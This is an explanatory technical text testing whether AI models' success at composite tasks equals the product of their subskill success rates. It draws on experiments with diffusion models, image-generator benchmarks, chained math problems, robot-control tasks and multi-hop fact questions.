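In the quantization theory, each subskill is learned in a jump, while the product rule also works if subskills improve gradually. The most direct test is to measure each subskill separately, with a continuous score, at closely spaced points in a single training run. If the subskills climb steadily while the composite score stays near zero, the product rule is the better explanation. The quantization theory is the better explanation if each subskill stays flat and then jumps, and the model starts to succeed at the composite task when the last subskill jumps.

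Another test would compare two tasks that share the same rarest subskill, one needing two subskills and the other ten. If the quantization theory is right, the model should become able to do both at the same time. If instead the subskills improve gradually and none is yet perfect, it should master the ten-subskill task later. Researchers would need to check that the model had already learned to combine the subskills, since the parity experiments show that this learning can cause a separate delay.

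Average scores on random combinations of skills, such as GPT-4's on Skill-Mix, can't show whether a model is partly reliable at every skill or perfect at some and lacking the rest. In both cases, the average would fall steadily as more skills are combined. Testing each combination many times would distinguish the two.

Even a clear jump in a subskill might have smooth progress underneath it. To answer a three-digit parity question, a network has to pick out all three digits, so what looks like one quantum could itself be a small composite task. In the solvable model, a skill's strength grows continuously from the start, long before the growth is noticeable.

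## Combining concepts in image-generating diffusion models

Researchers can conveniently measure subskills separately in a small image generator, because they can choose exactly which combinations it sees and follow each subskill through a single training run. In the main experiment of *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, a diffusion model learned to make pictures of circles and triangles.

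Each image was 28 pixels square and showed one shape on a blank background. The shape was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The 5,000 training images included only four of the eight possible combinations. The researchers described each requested image to the model with three digits, one each for shape, color and size, so that a failure couldn't come from misreading a sentence.

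The researchers measured how unfamiliar a request was by its concept distance, the number of attributes in which the requested image differs from the most similar kind of image seen in training.

| Concept distance | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 (in the training data) | Large red circle, large red triangle, small red circle, large blue circle |
| 1 | Small red triangle, large blue triangle, small blue circle |
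| 2 | Small blue triangle |

After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the model generated 50 images of every combination. Three classifiers, one per attribute, estimated the probability that an image had the requested shape, color and size. The image's score was the product of the three probabilities. A perfect image scores 1, and an image scores one-eighth if every classifier gives a probability of one-half. The classifiers made no mistakes on test images from the original dataset.

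The model learned the training combinations first. It produced rough shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch, but made nearly everything red until about the tenth. It learned to make blue shapes at distance 1 around epoch 20. It learned to make the small blue triangle, at distance 2, around epoch 40, and the score for that combination rose suddenly. When the researchers added a fourth attribute, a white or black background, the model again learned combinations in order of concept distance, up to a distance of 3.

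### Did multiplication cause the jump?

The paper attributes the sudden rise to the way that progress on the three attributes multiplies. But the score was a product by construction, so it would have behaved like a product whatever the model had learned. (An appendix defines the score differently, as the share of the 50 images with all three attributes right. That version could test the product rule, if someone compared it with the product of the three separate success rates, but the paper doesn't make the comparison.)

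An additive score, which gives credit for each attribute separately, rose smoothly over the same period. For example, suppose shape and size are each right 98% of the time, while color improves from 5% to 95%. The product of the three rates rises from 5% to 91%, while their average rises only from 67% to 97%.

In this example, though, the product is almost the same as the success rate for color alone. The measured curves followed a similar pattern. Late in training, the model could already handle shape and size but was still poor at changing color, so the jump in overall success was mostly a jump in color. One late subskill can produce such a jump without gradual gains multiplying together. The multiplication explains why getting shape and size right did so little for overall success, but not why color was late or why it then improved quickly.

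Color was the attribute that held the model back on the three unseen blue combinations, but on the small red triangle it was shape.

A bigger problem for the product rule is that the model's success rate for color depended on what it had to combine color with. It could first make blue circles of the size it had seen in training, then blue shapes at distance 1, and only about 20 epochs later a small blue triangle. Multiplying the success rates for color on the large blue circle, shape on the large red triangle and size on the small red circle would have predicted success with the small blue triangle by epoch 20, far too early. The paper's toy formula, which assumes a system learns each subskill once and for all, leaves out this delay. The model had to learn to use color in a new combination, much as the networks in the parity experiments had to learn to combine parts they already had.

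### Rare examples, awkward pairings and photographs

The researchers also varied how many examples of one training combination the model saw, from none to 300. With about ten large blue circles, it quickly learned to change color. It learned to change shape only once the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. In both cases, it needed more examples to generate combinations outside the training data than to reproduce those inside it.

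They suggest that a developer might be able to keep a harmful ability out of an image generator without removing every relevant picture, if the number left is below the threshold. This looks risky given the color result, because ten examples would be easy to miss in a large dataset, and the experiment gives no way to work out the threshold for a different concept or a larger model.

The combinations in a model's training data can matter as much as the number of examples. In one version of the experiment, the only small shape in the training data was a blue triangle, so the model had no examples of small circles. The data included both sizes, both colors and both shapes, but when the researchers asked for small circles, in either color, the model produced small triangles.

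Fine-tuning didn't fix this. After further training that included large blue triangles, the model still turned small circles into triangles. When the researchers added small circles instead, the model forgot some of what it had learned about color and shape. They had kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, as high as in the original training.

In experiments reported in an appendix, swapping the values of an attribute could change the result. One mirror image of this awkward arrangement worked perfectly, and one mirror image of the original, easier arrangement failed. Swapping values leaves every concept distance unchanged, so concept distance alone doesn't determine what a model can combine. The paper treats concept distance only as a baseline, since the measure counts a change of color and a change of shape as equally large.

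The researchers then tried 15,000 photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair color as the attributes. The results partly matched the earlier pattern. Combinations at distance 1 generally came before the one at distance 2, but the model learned one of the distance-1 combinations before those in its training data. The researchers put this down to the photographs showing more women than men. The model learned to generate women sooner.

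Success was also harder to measure with faces. On real photographs, the classifiers were 96% accurate for gender, 86% for facial expression and 95% for hair color. If their errors were independent, the classifiers would get all three attributes right on only 78% of images, so even a perfect generator would appear to fail about a fifth of the time.

### Abilities that a prompt can't reach

Color may have been late because of a property of the data that Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) call the concept signal. In the experiments on artificial data in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, how fast a model learned a concept, and therefore the order in which it learned several, depended on this signal, which can differ between equally common attributes. This explains the delay better than the fact that three of the four training combinations were red. Three were also large and three were circles, so if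 that imbalance were the cause, small shapes and triangles should have been just as slow.

Researchers tracked training in a "concept space", where each axis represents one independent concept, such as color or size. A model's progress traces a path through this space, and sharp turns in the path coincided with the model gaining abilities that ordinary prompts couldn't yet bring out. The researchers could get the model to change a concept correctly by intervening on its internal representations, while a plain prompt still failed.

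Under the product rule, a request therefore succeeds only if the model is able to make the image and the prompt activates that ability. A test that uses only prompts measures the ability and its activation together, so if activation comes late, the score can jump long after the model has become able to make the image. Park and colleagues studied only toy datasets and offer the claim about generative models in general as a hypothesis.

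Color, shape and size are separate attributes of one object, but in most real images, small features form parts and parts form objects. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) studies this kind of structure using data from simple grammars, in which fixed rules expand each symbol into smaller ones. The diffusion models learned the rules level by level and needed more data for deeper levels.

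The paper predicts that a model trained on limited data will produce output that makes sense in small parts but not as a whole, and that these parts will get larger with training. Models trained on web text and on photographs behaved this way.

The product rule would predict too low a success rate here. Output that follows the rules up to a high level must also follow those at the levels below it, so the chance of getting everything right is the chance of getting the highest level right. Multiplying the success rates for all the levels would count the same failures several times.

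### Real image generators and longer requests

A user of a commercial image generator might ask for several objects in particular colors, numbers and positions. As with longer sums, the product rule predicts that the success rate will decline steadily as requirements are added. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test, partly modeled on Skill-Mix, that can check this prediction. Each prompt asks for one object and one to seven extra concepts, drawn at random from eight categories, such as colors, textures, styles and spatial relations. GPT-4o writes the prompt, then answers a yes-or-no question about the image for every concept. An image passes only if every answer is yes.

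The table uses scores from the test's leaderboard, Princeton Visual AI's *A Compositional Benchmark for Evaluating Text-to-Image Models*. The scores cover two models from that period, with 300 prompts for each number of extra concepts. If the basic object always appears, doubling the number of extra concepts should square the success rate, so each prediction is the square of the model's score with half as many extra concepts.

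| Extra concepts | DALL-E 3, measured | DALL-E 3, predicted | Playground v2.5, measured | Playground v2.5, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | – | 70% | – |
| 2 | 61% | 69% | 46% | 49% |
| 3 | 50% | – | 22% | – |
| 4 | 27% | 37% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 17% | – | 7% | – |
| 6 | 11% | 25% | 2% | 5% |
| 7 | 8% | – | 0% | – |

Both models scored below every prediction, as did two others on the leaderboard, DeepFloyd IF and SDXL Base. Allowing for images without the basic object would only raise the predictions.

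Grading errors don't easily explain the gap. GPT-4o's grades matched those of the majority of human judges on 81% of images, so errors were common. But if GPT-4o wrongly rejected each correct concept at a fixed rate, all the scores would be lower and the squaring pattern would still hold.

However, the average concept was probably harder in longer prompts. Style was one of the easiest categories, and each prompt could include only one style. With a single extra concept, DALL-E 3 got every color and style right but only 75% of numbers and 61% of spatial relations. If longer prompts had a larger share of hard concepts, success would fall faster than the squaring suggests, even with independent concepts.

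Wu and colleagues propose that another cause is a shortage of training captions that combine many of the eight categories. They looked at 1,000 captions from LAION-5B, a dataset that many developers used to train image generators. The captions that mentioned an object drew on 2.75 categories on average, and none drew on more than six. Only 20 captions described a spatial relation, while 476 mentioned a color.

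### Doubling the number of requirements

In a later test, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people judge each requirement. The test has 800 prompts written from templates, with 100 for each number of requirements from three to ten. A requirement is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation, so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Kamath, Chang and colleagues created the test because the older GenEval had become too easy. Human judges found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image passed 97% of GenEval's prompts when it got expanded versions of them.

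On GenEval 2, the same model met every requirement in 58% of the shortest prompts and 4% of the longest. If p is the chance of meeting each requirement, the product rule gives a simple prediction for prompts of different lengths:

$$P_{2n} = p^{2n} = (p^n)^2 = P_n^2$$

The success rate with six requirements should therefore be the square of the rate with three, and so on. The table shows three such comparisons for six models, using the original prompt wording.

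| Model | 6 requirements: predicted, measured | 8 requirements: predicted, measured | 10 requirements: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 34%, 36% | 34%, 20% | 18%, 4% |
| Qwen-Image | 34%, 34% | 21%, 20% | 16%, 2% |
| Bagel | 21%, 14% | 12%, 6% | 3%, 2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 23%, 26% | 8%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 21%, 14% | 12%, 2% | 1%, 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 27%, 8% | 9%, 4% | 3%, 0% |

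With six requirements, the predictions are close for Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev. With eight or ten, every model did worse than predicted, sometimes by a lot. Each score comes from only 50 images, so a score near 30% could easily be off by 13 points, and squaring the score carries the error into the prediction. Such errors could explain any one gap in the table, but they're unlikely to explain why all 12 results for the longer prompts are below the predictions.

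Gemini's success rates for each type of requirement allow a rough check of whether the longer prompts simply contain harder requirements. It got 99% of objects right, 91% of attributes, 70% of counts and 70% of positions. One prompt with ten requirements is "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin", which has three objects, three attributes, two counts and two positions. Multiplying the rates for all ten gives 18%.

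Gemini passed only two of the 50 prompts with ten requirements (4%). This isn't a precise test, because the rates are averages over prompts of all lengths, and other prompts have a different mix of requirements. Still, it suggests that a requirement becomes harder to meet when a prompt has many others. For example, drawing exactly six rabbits may be harder when the picture must also include motorcycles and a violin.

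The table also shows why the ability to combine concepts can seem to appear suddenly. Between Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Gemini, success with three requirements rose only from 52% to 58%, but success with six rose from 8% to 36%. The product rule predicts a much smaller increase at six, from 27% to 34%. So the newer model seems to have improved mainly at combining requirements, as the language models did when they practiced pairs of skills. The samples are small, though, and with six requirements Stable Diffusion 3 Medium fell much further below the product rule's prediction than the other five models did.

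Kamath and colleagues improved some models' results without further training by having GPT-4o expand each prompt into a detailed description of the same scene. FLUX.1-dev then met every requirement in 30% of prompts, up from 15%, while Gemini improved by only about one percentage point. The FLUX.1-dev result looks like a real-system example of what Park and colleagues found, in which the model had an ability that short prompts didn't bring out. But GPT-4o may have contributed by planning the scene.

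### Newer models and an easily misread score

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, tested newer image generators on GenEval 2, using an automatic judge instead of people. FLUX.2-Klein, a model with 9 billion parameters, scored 79% on individual requirements but only 34% on whole prompts. It would be natural to read the second number as the share of prompts that the model fully met, but the score is more forgiving than that. For each requirement, the judge gives a probability that the image meets it, and the prompt's score is the geometric mean:

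$$\text{prompt score} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose the judge gives an image a 99% probability of meeting each of four requirements and a 1% probability of meeting the fifth. The ordinary average is 79%, the geometric mean is 39% and the product is 1%. The image almost certainly fails, but it still gets more than a third of the points under the geometric mean. Kamath and colleagues' results show the same effect on real images. Gemini's prompt score was 45%, but human judges found that its images met all the requirements for only 31% of prompts.

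The score can't test the product rule the way the human judgments can. If the judge gave every requirement 79%, the geometric mean would be 79% whether the prompt had three requirements or ten. Long prompts score lower mainly because they give the model more chances to fail badly at something.

The table gives the prompt score at four lengths for FLUX.2-Klein, for the more expensive FLUX.2-dev, and for FLUX.2-Klein with the paper's repair method.

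| Requirements | FLUX.2-Klein | FLUX.2-dev | FLUX.2-Klein with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 39% | 49% | 79% |
| 7 | 23% | 32% | 71% |
| 10 | 17% | 18% | 48% |

FLUX.2-dev is about ten points better on short prompts but has almost no advantage on the longest. In a test with 240 of the prompts, a December 2025 version of Qwen-Image scored 77% on single requirements and 31% on whole prompts. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a newer benchmark for leading image models, cites two later generators, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5, both released in 2026.

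### Repairing one requirement at a time

The repair method raised FLUX.2-Klein's score across all prompts from 34% to 71% without retraining the model. A language model that can also read images first turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements. Separate tools then check each image against the list. For example, an object detector counts the rabbits, and a depth estimate shows whether they are behind the violin.

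If something is wrong, the system either edits the image or generates a new one. An edit can often correct a color or add a missing object, but fixing an object's position usually requires a new image. The system stops when an image passes every check or after 32 runs of the image model. If no image has passed by then, it returns the best attempt.

The repairs work partly because an image that already meets nine of ten requirements needs only the tenth fixed, while a new image has to get all ten right at once. Generating 32 images and picking the one an automatic scorer rated highest raised the score only to 42%, although it used more than twice as many runs of the image model as the repairs did.

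Both kinds of repair mattered, since the score fell to 64% when the researchers allowed only edits after the first image or only new images. Most of the improvement came from counting, where the judge's average score rose from 58% to 85%. Positions rose from 75% to 81%, while objects were nearly perfect from the start. This fits the product rule, because counting was one of the weakest subskills. The weakest category, actions such as chasing, rose only from 38% to 42%. But this result may reflect the judge more than the images, because Kamath and colleagues found that a similar automatic judge was much stricter than people about actions.

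The method did less well on prompts from outside GenEval 2. On DrawBench, a set of 200 more varied prompts, people had no significant preference between its images and those from unrepaired FLUX.2-Klein, either for how well the images matched the prompt or for how good they looked. One likely reason is that the first step, listing the prompt's requirements, is harder with ordinary language. The system's list included every requirement for 98% of the GenEval 2 prompts, which come from templates, but for only 74% of the DrawBench prompts. If the list leaves out a requirement, the later checks won't test whether the image meets it.

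## Do language models match the product of their subskills?

Researchers can test the product rule directly with grade-school math by joining two word problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first and a model has to get both right. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) made 1,200 such pairs from GSM8K, a standard set of problems, in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. In one pair, the model must work out how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, then use the answer, six, as the size of a locker in the second problem.

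The researchers also tested each model on the two problems in each pair separately, with the missing number filled in. If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second, the product rule predicts that it will solve S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. A model that solves 90% of each set should solve 81% of the pairs. Averaging over easy and hard problems can distort this prediction, but if hard problems tended to be paired with each other, models would do better than predicted.

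Most of the models did worse than the product of their subskills. Hosseini and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model from each of four families. The cheap models did about as well or slightly worse on single problems, but their composition gap was 2 to 12 times as large. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, for example, nearly matched GPT-4o on single problems but had a larger composition gap. Specialized training didn't close the gap. A small version of Qwen2.5-Math, a model built for mathematics, solved more than 80% of a set of high-school competition problems but less than 60% of the chained grade-school problems.

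Continued training on single problems could even hurt performance on the pairs. Fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 on GSM8K solutions raised its score on the pairs for about 100 training steps and then lowered it, while its score on single problems kept improving.

To find where the models went wrong, the researchers split the chance of solving both problems in a chained prompt into the chance of solving the first and the chance of solving the second given a correct first answer. For some models, both chances were lower than their scores on single problems. Models overlooked details in the first problem, such as the words "per month", when the prompt contained a second. They also often made small mistakes in the second problem after solving the first correctly. Putting an unrelated problem before the second one lowered accuracy on it only slightly, so much of the difficulty came from having to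 use the earlier answer.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* found that the strongest models now lose only a few points when a question becomes part of a longer task. Smaller models, and large ones that have to answer without writing out their reasoning, can still fall far short.

### Adding a factor for combining

A simple repair to the product rule is to treat combining as one more thing that a model can be good or bad at:

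$$P = c \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

When c is 1, the original rule holds. When c is 0.5, the model succeeds half as often as the rule predicts. The composition gap is (1 − c) times the product of the subskill success rates, so if c stays fixed below 1 while the subskills improve, the gap widens.

The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model from the Skill-Mix experiments shows c moving separately from the parts. Its c for pairs of skills was 0.63 before fine-tuning, 0.20 after training on single skills, and 0.65 when the training included pairs. For a chain of two math problems, c has two parts of its own:

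$$c = \frac{\text{first solved in the chain}}{p_1} \times \frac{\text{second solved, given the first}}{p_2}$$

The first fraction measures distraction, and the second measures how well the model uses the earlier answer.

There is a catch. Anyone can make this formula fit any result by choosing c afterward, so c explains nothing until someone shows that it behaves in a regular way, or that training can change it while leaving the subskills alone. It also soaks up every mistake in the measurements. If a grader rejects correct answers, or if the task needs a subskill that nobody thought to test, c goes down. (It can also rise above 1, if a model tends to succeed at all its subskills on the same items.)

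### When a model can do every step

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, looked for cases in harder mathematics where models can solve the individual steps but fail to combine them. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking break each problem into intermediate steps, or milestones, that a model could attempt one at a time. They then gave six models the whole problem with no help, with a list of the milestones, and with the list plus every milestone's answer.

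On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every milestone separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given all the milestone answers. Wang and colleagues call this a composition gap too, but they count problems rather than measure a shortfall from the product rule.

Part of it came from bad grading. GPT-5.5 reviewed the failures and attributed 22% to 29% of them to errors such as correct answers that the checking program couldn't read or faulty reference answers. Without those errors, the range falls to between 24% and 37%.

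What remains is still hard to interpret, because "solved" means only at least one success in eight attempts. If a model solves each of two milestones a quarter of the time, it has an 81% chance of passing both milestone tests. If the whole problem requires only those two milestones, the product rule gives the model a 1-in-16 chance per attempt, and it will fail all eight attempts 60% of the time. So a model can seem able to do every step but unable to combine them, even when c is exactly 1.

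That explanation doesn't work when the model is given the milestone answers, because then it needs only the last step, which turns them into a final answer. But the researchers never tested the last step alone, since its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model that fails even with the milestone answers might be bad at combining, or it might find the last step hard. An audit also found that some lists of milestones left out a necessary step.

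Wang and colleagues took 18 problems that they had judged to be real failures to combine skills and reran them on a different model with 8 billion parameters, giving it all the milestone answers. It solved 16 of them at least once. For one of the other two, the model had solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but it still failed the full problem all eight times when given both answers. With the same information, gpt-oss-20b solved that problem in six of eight attempts. This is a much clearer example of a failure to combine skills, but it is only one problem.

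The percentages are also weak evidence of how common such failures are in general, because the researchers kept only the 354 problems that a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters had failed eight times while solving every milestone at least once. The largest of the six models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, was well behind the best available by the time the study appeared.

With the right list of milestones, a small Qwen model solved 45% of 38 competition problems it had previously failed, compared with 13% when the list came from another problem. Knowing which steps to take is therefore a subskill of its own, and testing the steps one by one does not measure it.

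### Robots that have practiced the parts

*ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained five robot-control models on a set of simple tasks, then tested them on new tasks that combined the same skills. Some skills were physical, such as pouring or pushing. Others involved following the instruction, such as picking objects by color or taking exactly two. In a combined task, the robot might have to stack the smallest red cube on a green one. The study ran 2,700 physical trials on two robots, one with a single arm and one with two.

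The best model, Pi0.5, averaged 83% on the skills that the combined tasks needed but completed 16% of those tasks with the single-arm robot. The two numbers aren't comparable, because only the 83% includes partial credit. Counting only full successes, Pi0.5 scored 46.2% on the physical tasks and 94.3% on the instruction tasks.

Wu and colleagues report enough results to estimate roughly what the product rule would predict, though they don't calculate it themselves. Ten of the 12 single-arm combinations need one physical skill and two instruction skills, so the prediction is 0.462 × 0.943², or 41%. The other two need a second physical skill, which lowers the prediction to 19%. The average across all 12 is 37%. The table shows the same calculation for four of the models.

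| Model | One arm: predicted, measured | Two arms: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 37%, 16% | 20%, 17% |
| Motus | 15%, 11% | 7%, 8% |
| LingBot-VLA | 10%, 3% | 1%, 0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 8%, 3% | 1%, 2% |

The fifth model, SmolVLA, never completed a combined task, and the rule predicts almost no successes for it.

About two-thirds of Pi0.5's drop from 83% to 16% comes from stricter scoring and ordinary multiplication. The rest is a composition gap, with c at about 0.4. On two-arm tasks, the models did about as well as the rule predicts, which is surprising because those tasks also require the arms to work together.

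That match may be a coincidence. The robot showed it understood an instruction by picking something up and putting it down, so the instruction scores already include a physical action. Multiplying them counts that action more than once, which makes the predictions too low, probably more so for the two-armed robot, which did worse on the instruction tasks. Each measured rate also comes from only 120 attempts, so a score of 17% could easily be off by 7 points.

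The benchmark has its own measure of how much failure to attribute to combining skills, but it compares performance on a combined task with the average of the separate skills rather than their product. Suppose a task needs three independent skills, each of which works 80% of the time, and a robot gets credit only if all three work. It succeeds 51% of the time, as the product rule predicts, yet the measure would attribute 59% of its failures to combining skills.

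### Near-perfect skills that fail together

In the math and robot tests, the individual skills were imperfect, which makes c hard to determine. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) avoids this problem by using skills that are almost perfect alone. It uses soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers that go in front of a model's input and act like an instruction, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. One block taught a model to shift a string of digits to the left, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another taught it to swap neighboring digits, and others taught it to edit a name or a total in a record.

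The researchers then put two blocks in front of the same input, in the order the model should apply them. No model tested averaged more than 7.6% accuracy. When they called the model twice, feeding the output of the first skill into the second, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. For the record-editing skills, they included a pair only if each skill worked at least 90% of the time alone. The product rule therefore predicts at least 81% accuracy, and c was below 0.1.

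These results are not a reason to expect similar values from ordinary language models. The tested models had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the tasks were synthetic, and no new block had appeared with another new block during training. Leaving an empty gap of 20 positions between a digit skill and its input stopped most of the skills from working. Two calls also give the model more computation and a written intermediate result.

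Still, in the follow-up tests, digit skills combined almost perfectly with older operations they had been trained with. Retraining each skill next to other learned blocks also raised median accuracy on those pairs to 98.0% in one model and 95.3% in another. When the researchers swapped in fresh blocks that performed the same operations equally well alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. So the skills worked with the particular blocks they had been trained with rather than combining in general, and a single value of c for the whole model would have meant very little.

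Success can even depend on the order of the skills. *Skill Neologisms*, whose method the digit experiments follow, pooled results from both orders. In a replication, the success rate was about 13% in one order and between 44% and 90% in the other.

### Knowing two facts without connecting them

The same failure occurs more naturally when a model has to connect facts without writing down any steps. To answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", it has to recall who directed the film and then when that person was born. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models on questions like this with their written reasoning switched off. They kept a question only if the model could answer each of its single-fact parts. Each p is then close to 1, so accuracy on the whole question is a direct estimate of c.

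The main results are for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. When a question combined two facts from memory, the models answered correctly 37% to 64% of the time. With four or more facts, none got above 12%. When the prompt included the facts among many irrelevant ones, all three models answered every two-fact question correctly and at least 94% of three-fact questions. Their accuracy also fell when questions needed more than three facts. Kimi's fell from 99% with three facts to 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six.

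Adding a fixed penalty for each connection between facts doesn't fix the formula here. If connecting two facts succeeds 64% of the time, making three such connections should succeed 26% of the time, more than twice the rate any of these models achieved with four facts. Kimi's losses also get steeper with each added fact.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. The models got 19 or 20 right in each set of single-step questions, but only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions. The typical mistake is to answer only the first step, such as replying "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

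A model's ability to combine facts seems to depend more on what it practiced during training than on what it knows. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models learned facts about 100,000 invented people. If a person had never appeared in an example that combined facts, a model could name that person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but it could not answer a single question asking for the birthday of the person's friend. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compares language models with indistinguishable factual knowledge and finds a 47-point difference in how well they combine it. The better model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempts succeed, and the other was trained to imitate the written reasoning of a model that had learned that way. This comparison shows only a correlation between the training method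 and the ability to combine facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the cause inside a small transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact by itself and some of the facts in two-fact combinations. The researchers then tested the model on combinations that were not in that data.

| First fact practiced | Second fact practiced | Result on new combinations |
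|---|---|---|
| In combinations | In combinations | Perfect, after a delay |
| Only alone | In combinations | Partial success, later still |
| In combinations | Only alone | Near chance throughout |
| Only alone | Only alone | Near chance throughout |

The asymmetry comes from the network's layers, which process the input one after another. The lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers have to look up the second. But when the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only turn the result into an output. Training on a fact alone therefore never teaches the upper layers to look it up. When Zhang and colleagues made the two halves of the network share parameters and ran the input through twice, the network could answer all four kinds of combination.

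This gives c a concrete meaning, at least in one small network. The network stored each fact where the second half of the computation couldn't reach it. Writing out the intermediate answer avoids this problem because the model can then start again from the bottom layer, much as the second call did for the digit skills.

### How models learn to combine

If c depends on practice, training on combinations should raise it, but training on single skills might not. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tests this with operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list. One copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on single operations, and another was trained on sequences of them for the same number of steps.

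Practicing single operations made the model better at those but barely helped with sequences, while practicing sequences helped with both. The difference was greatest on a task that required working through separate branches of a calculation and then merging them. Both versions of the model were nearly perfect on the single operations, but the one that had practiced only those soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as problems got larger. Even with errors accumulating, 30 independent steps that each work 99% of the time would all succeed 74% of the time. The version that had practiced the whole task did much better, though it also declined sharply on larger problems.

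The paper's explanation is that intermediate results put a model in situations that single-operation practice never covers. A high score on a subskill may therefore apply only to the inputs that subskill normally gets. The second model may also have had more practice overall, because sequences contain more operations per example, but that can't be the main reason, since the two models did about equally well on single operations.

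Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, left one skill out of a model's reinforcement learning and then tried to add it back. The tasks were chains of functions that rearrange or alter strings of letters. Extra examples of the missing function alone didn't enable the model to use it in new chains, but examples of chains that contained it did. The same was true of routing, their term for choosing which earlier result to use next.

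It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model string functions one at a time, then trained it on combinations with reinforcement learning. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task in which the model had practiced only single skills. Training the model to predict the text of the same data had none of these effects.

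*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar experiment with the opposite outcome. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model's earlier supervised training had included two-part problems. Without them, the model made no progress, even though it had every subskill. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up on worked examples of combinations brought a model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50% with half as much training text.

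The results may be less contradictory than they look. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model succeeds by chance. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of eight-attempt batches will contain a success. Starting with short combinations or worked examples makes early successes much more common.

Once a model starts learning to combine skills, a little practice with combinations can improve its performance substantially. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of math problems scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained separately on two math skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed both.

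Scores on combined skills can rise by more than scores on single skills without any gain in c. *TimeThink* (2026), on models that answer questions about data over time, reports that reinforcement learning raised scores on single skills by 0.10 and on one set of combinations by 0.18. The paper takes this as proof that the model learned to combine skills, on the grounds that the whole can't improve by more than its parts. But under the product rule, if two skills both rise from 0.80 to 0.90, their product rises from 0.64 to 0.81, a gain of 0.17 with no change in c.

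Examples in a prompt follow the same pattern as examples in training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) marked two simple tasks with symbols, one for replacing words with their opposites and one for swapping their order. A query with both symbols required both operations. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the single tasks usually made the models worse at combining them. The models tended to match the query to whichever kind of example was most common and then do only that task.

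### What a late-arriving c does to a capability curve

Taking logarithms of the repaired rule separates the two sources of progress:

$$\ln P = \ln c + \ln p_1 + \dots + \ln p_n$$

Once the subskills are close to 1, their logarithms are close to zero and can barely increase. From then on, the curve for the composite task matches the curve for c.

The table gives an invented example with two subskills. The odds of success at each subskill equal the model's scale, in arbitrary units. The ability to combine the subskills appears later and improves faster. Its odds of success grow as the square of scale and reach 1 to 1 at a scale of 1,000.

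| Scale | Each subskill | Product rule | c | Composite task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 91% | 83% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99% | 99% |

Someone who measured only the subskills would expect success on the whole task by a scale of 10. At a scale of 100, the success rate is still 1%, and it then rises to 50% while each subskill improves by less than one percentage point. Separate tests of the subskills give early warning of a jump under the original product rule, but here they suggest a jump too early and then barely change when it happens.

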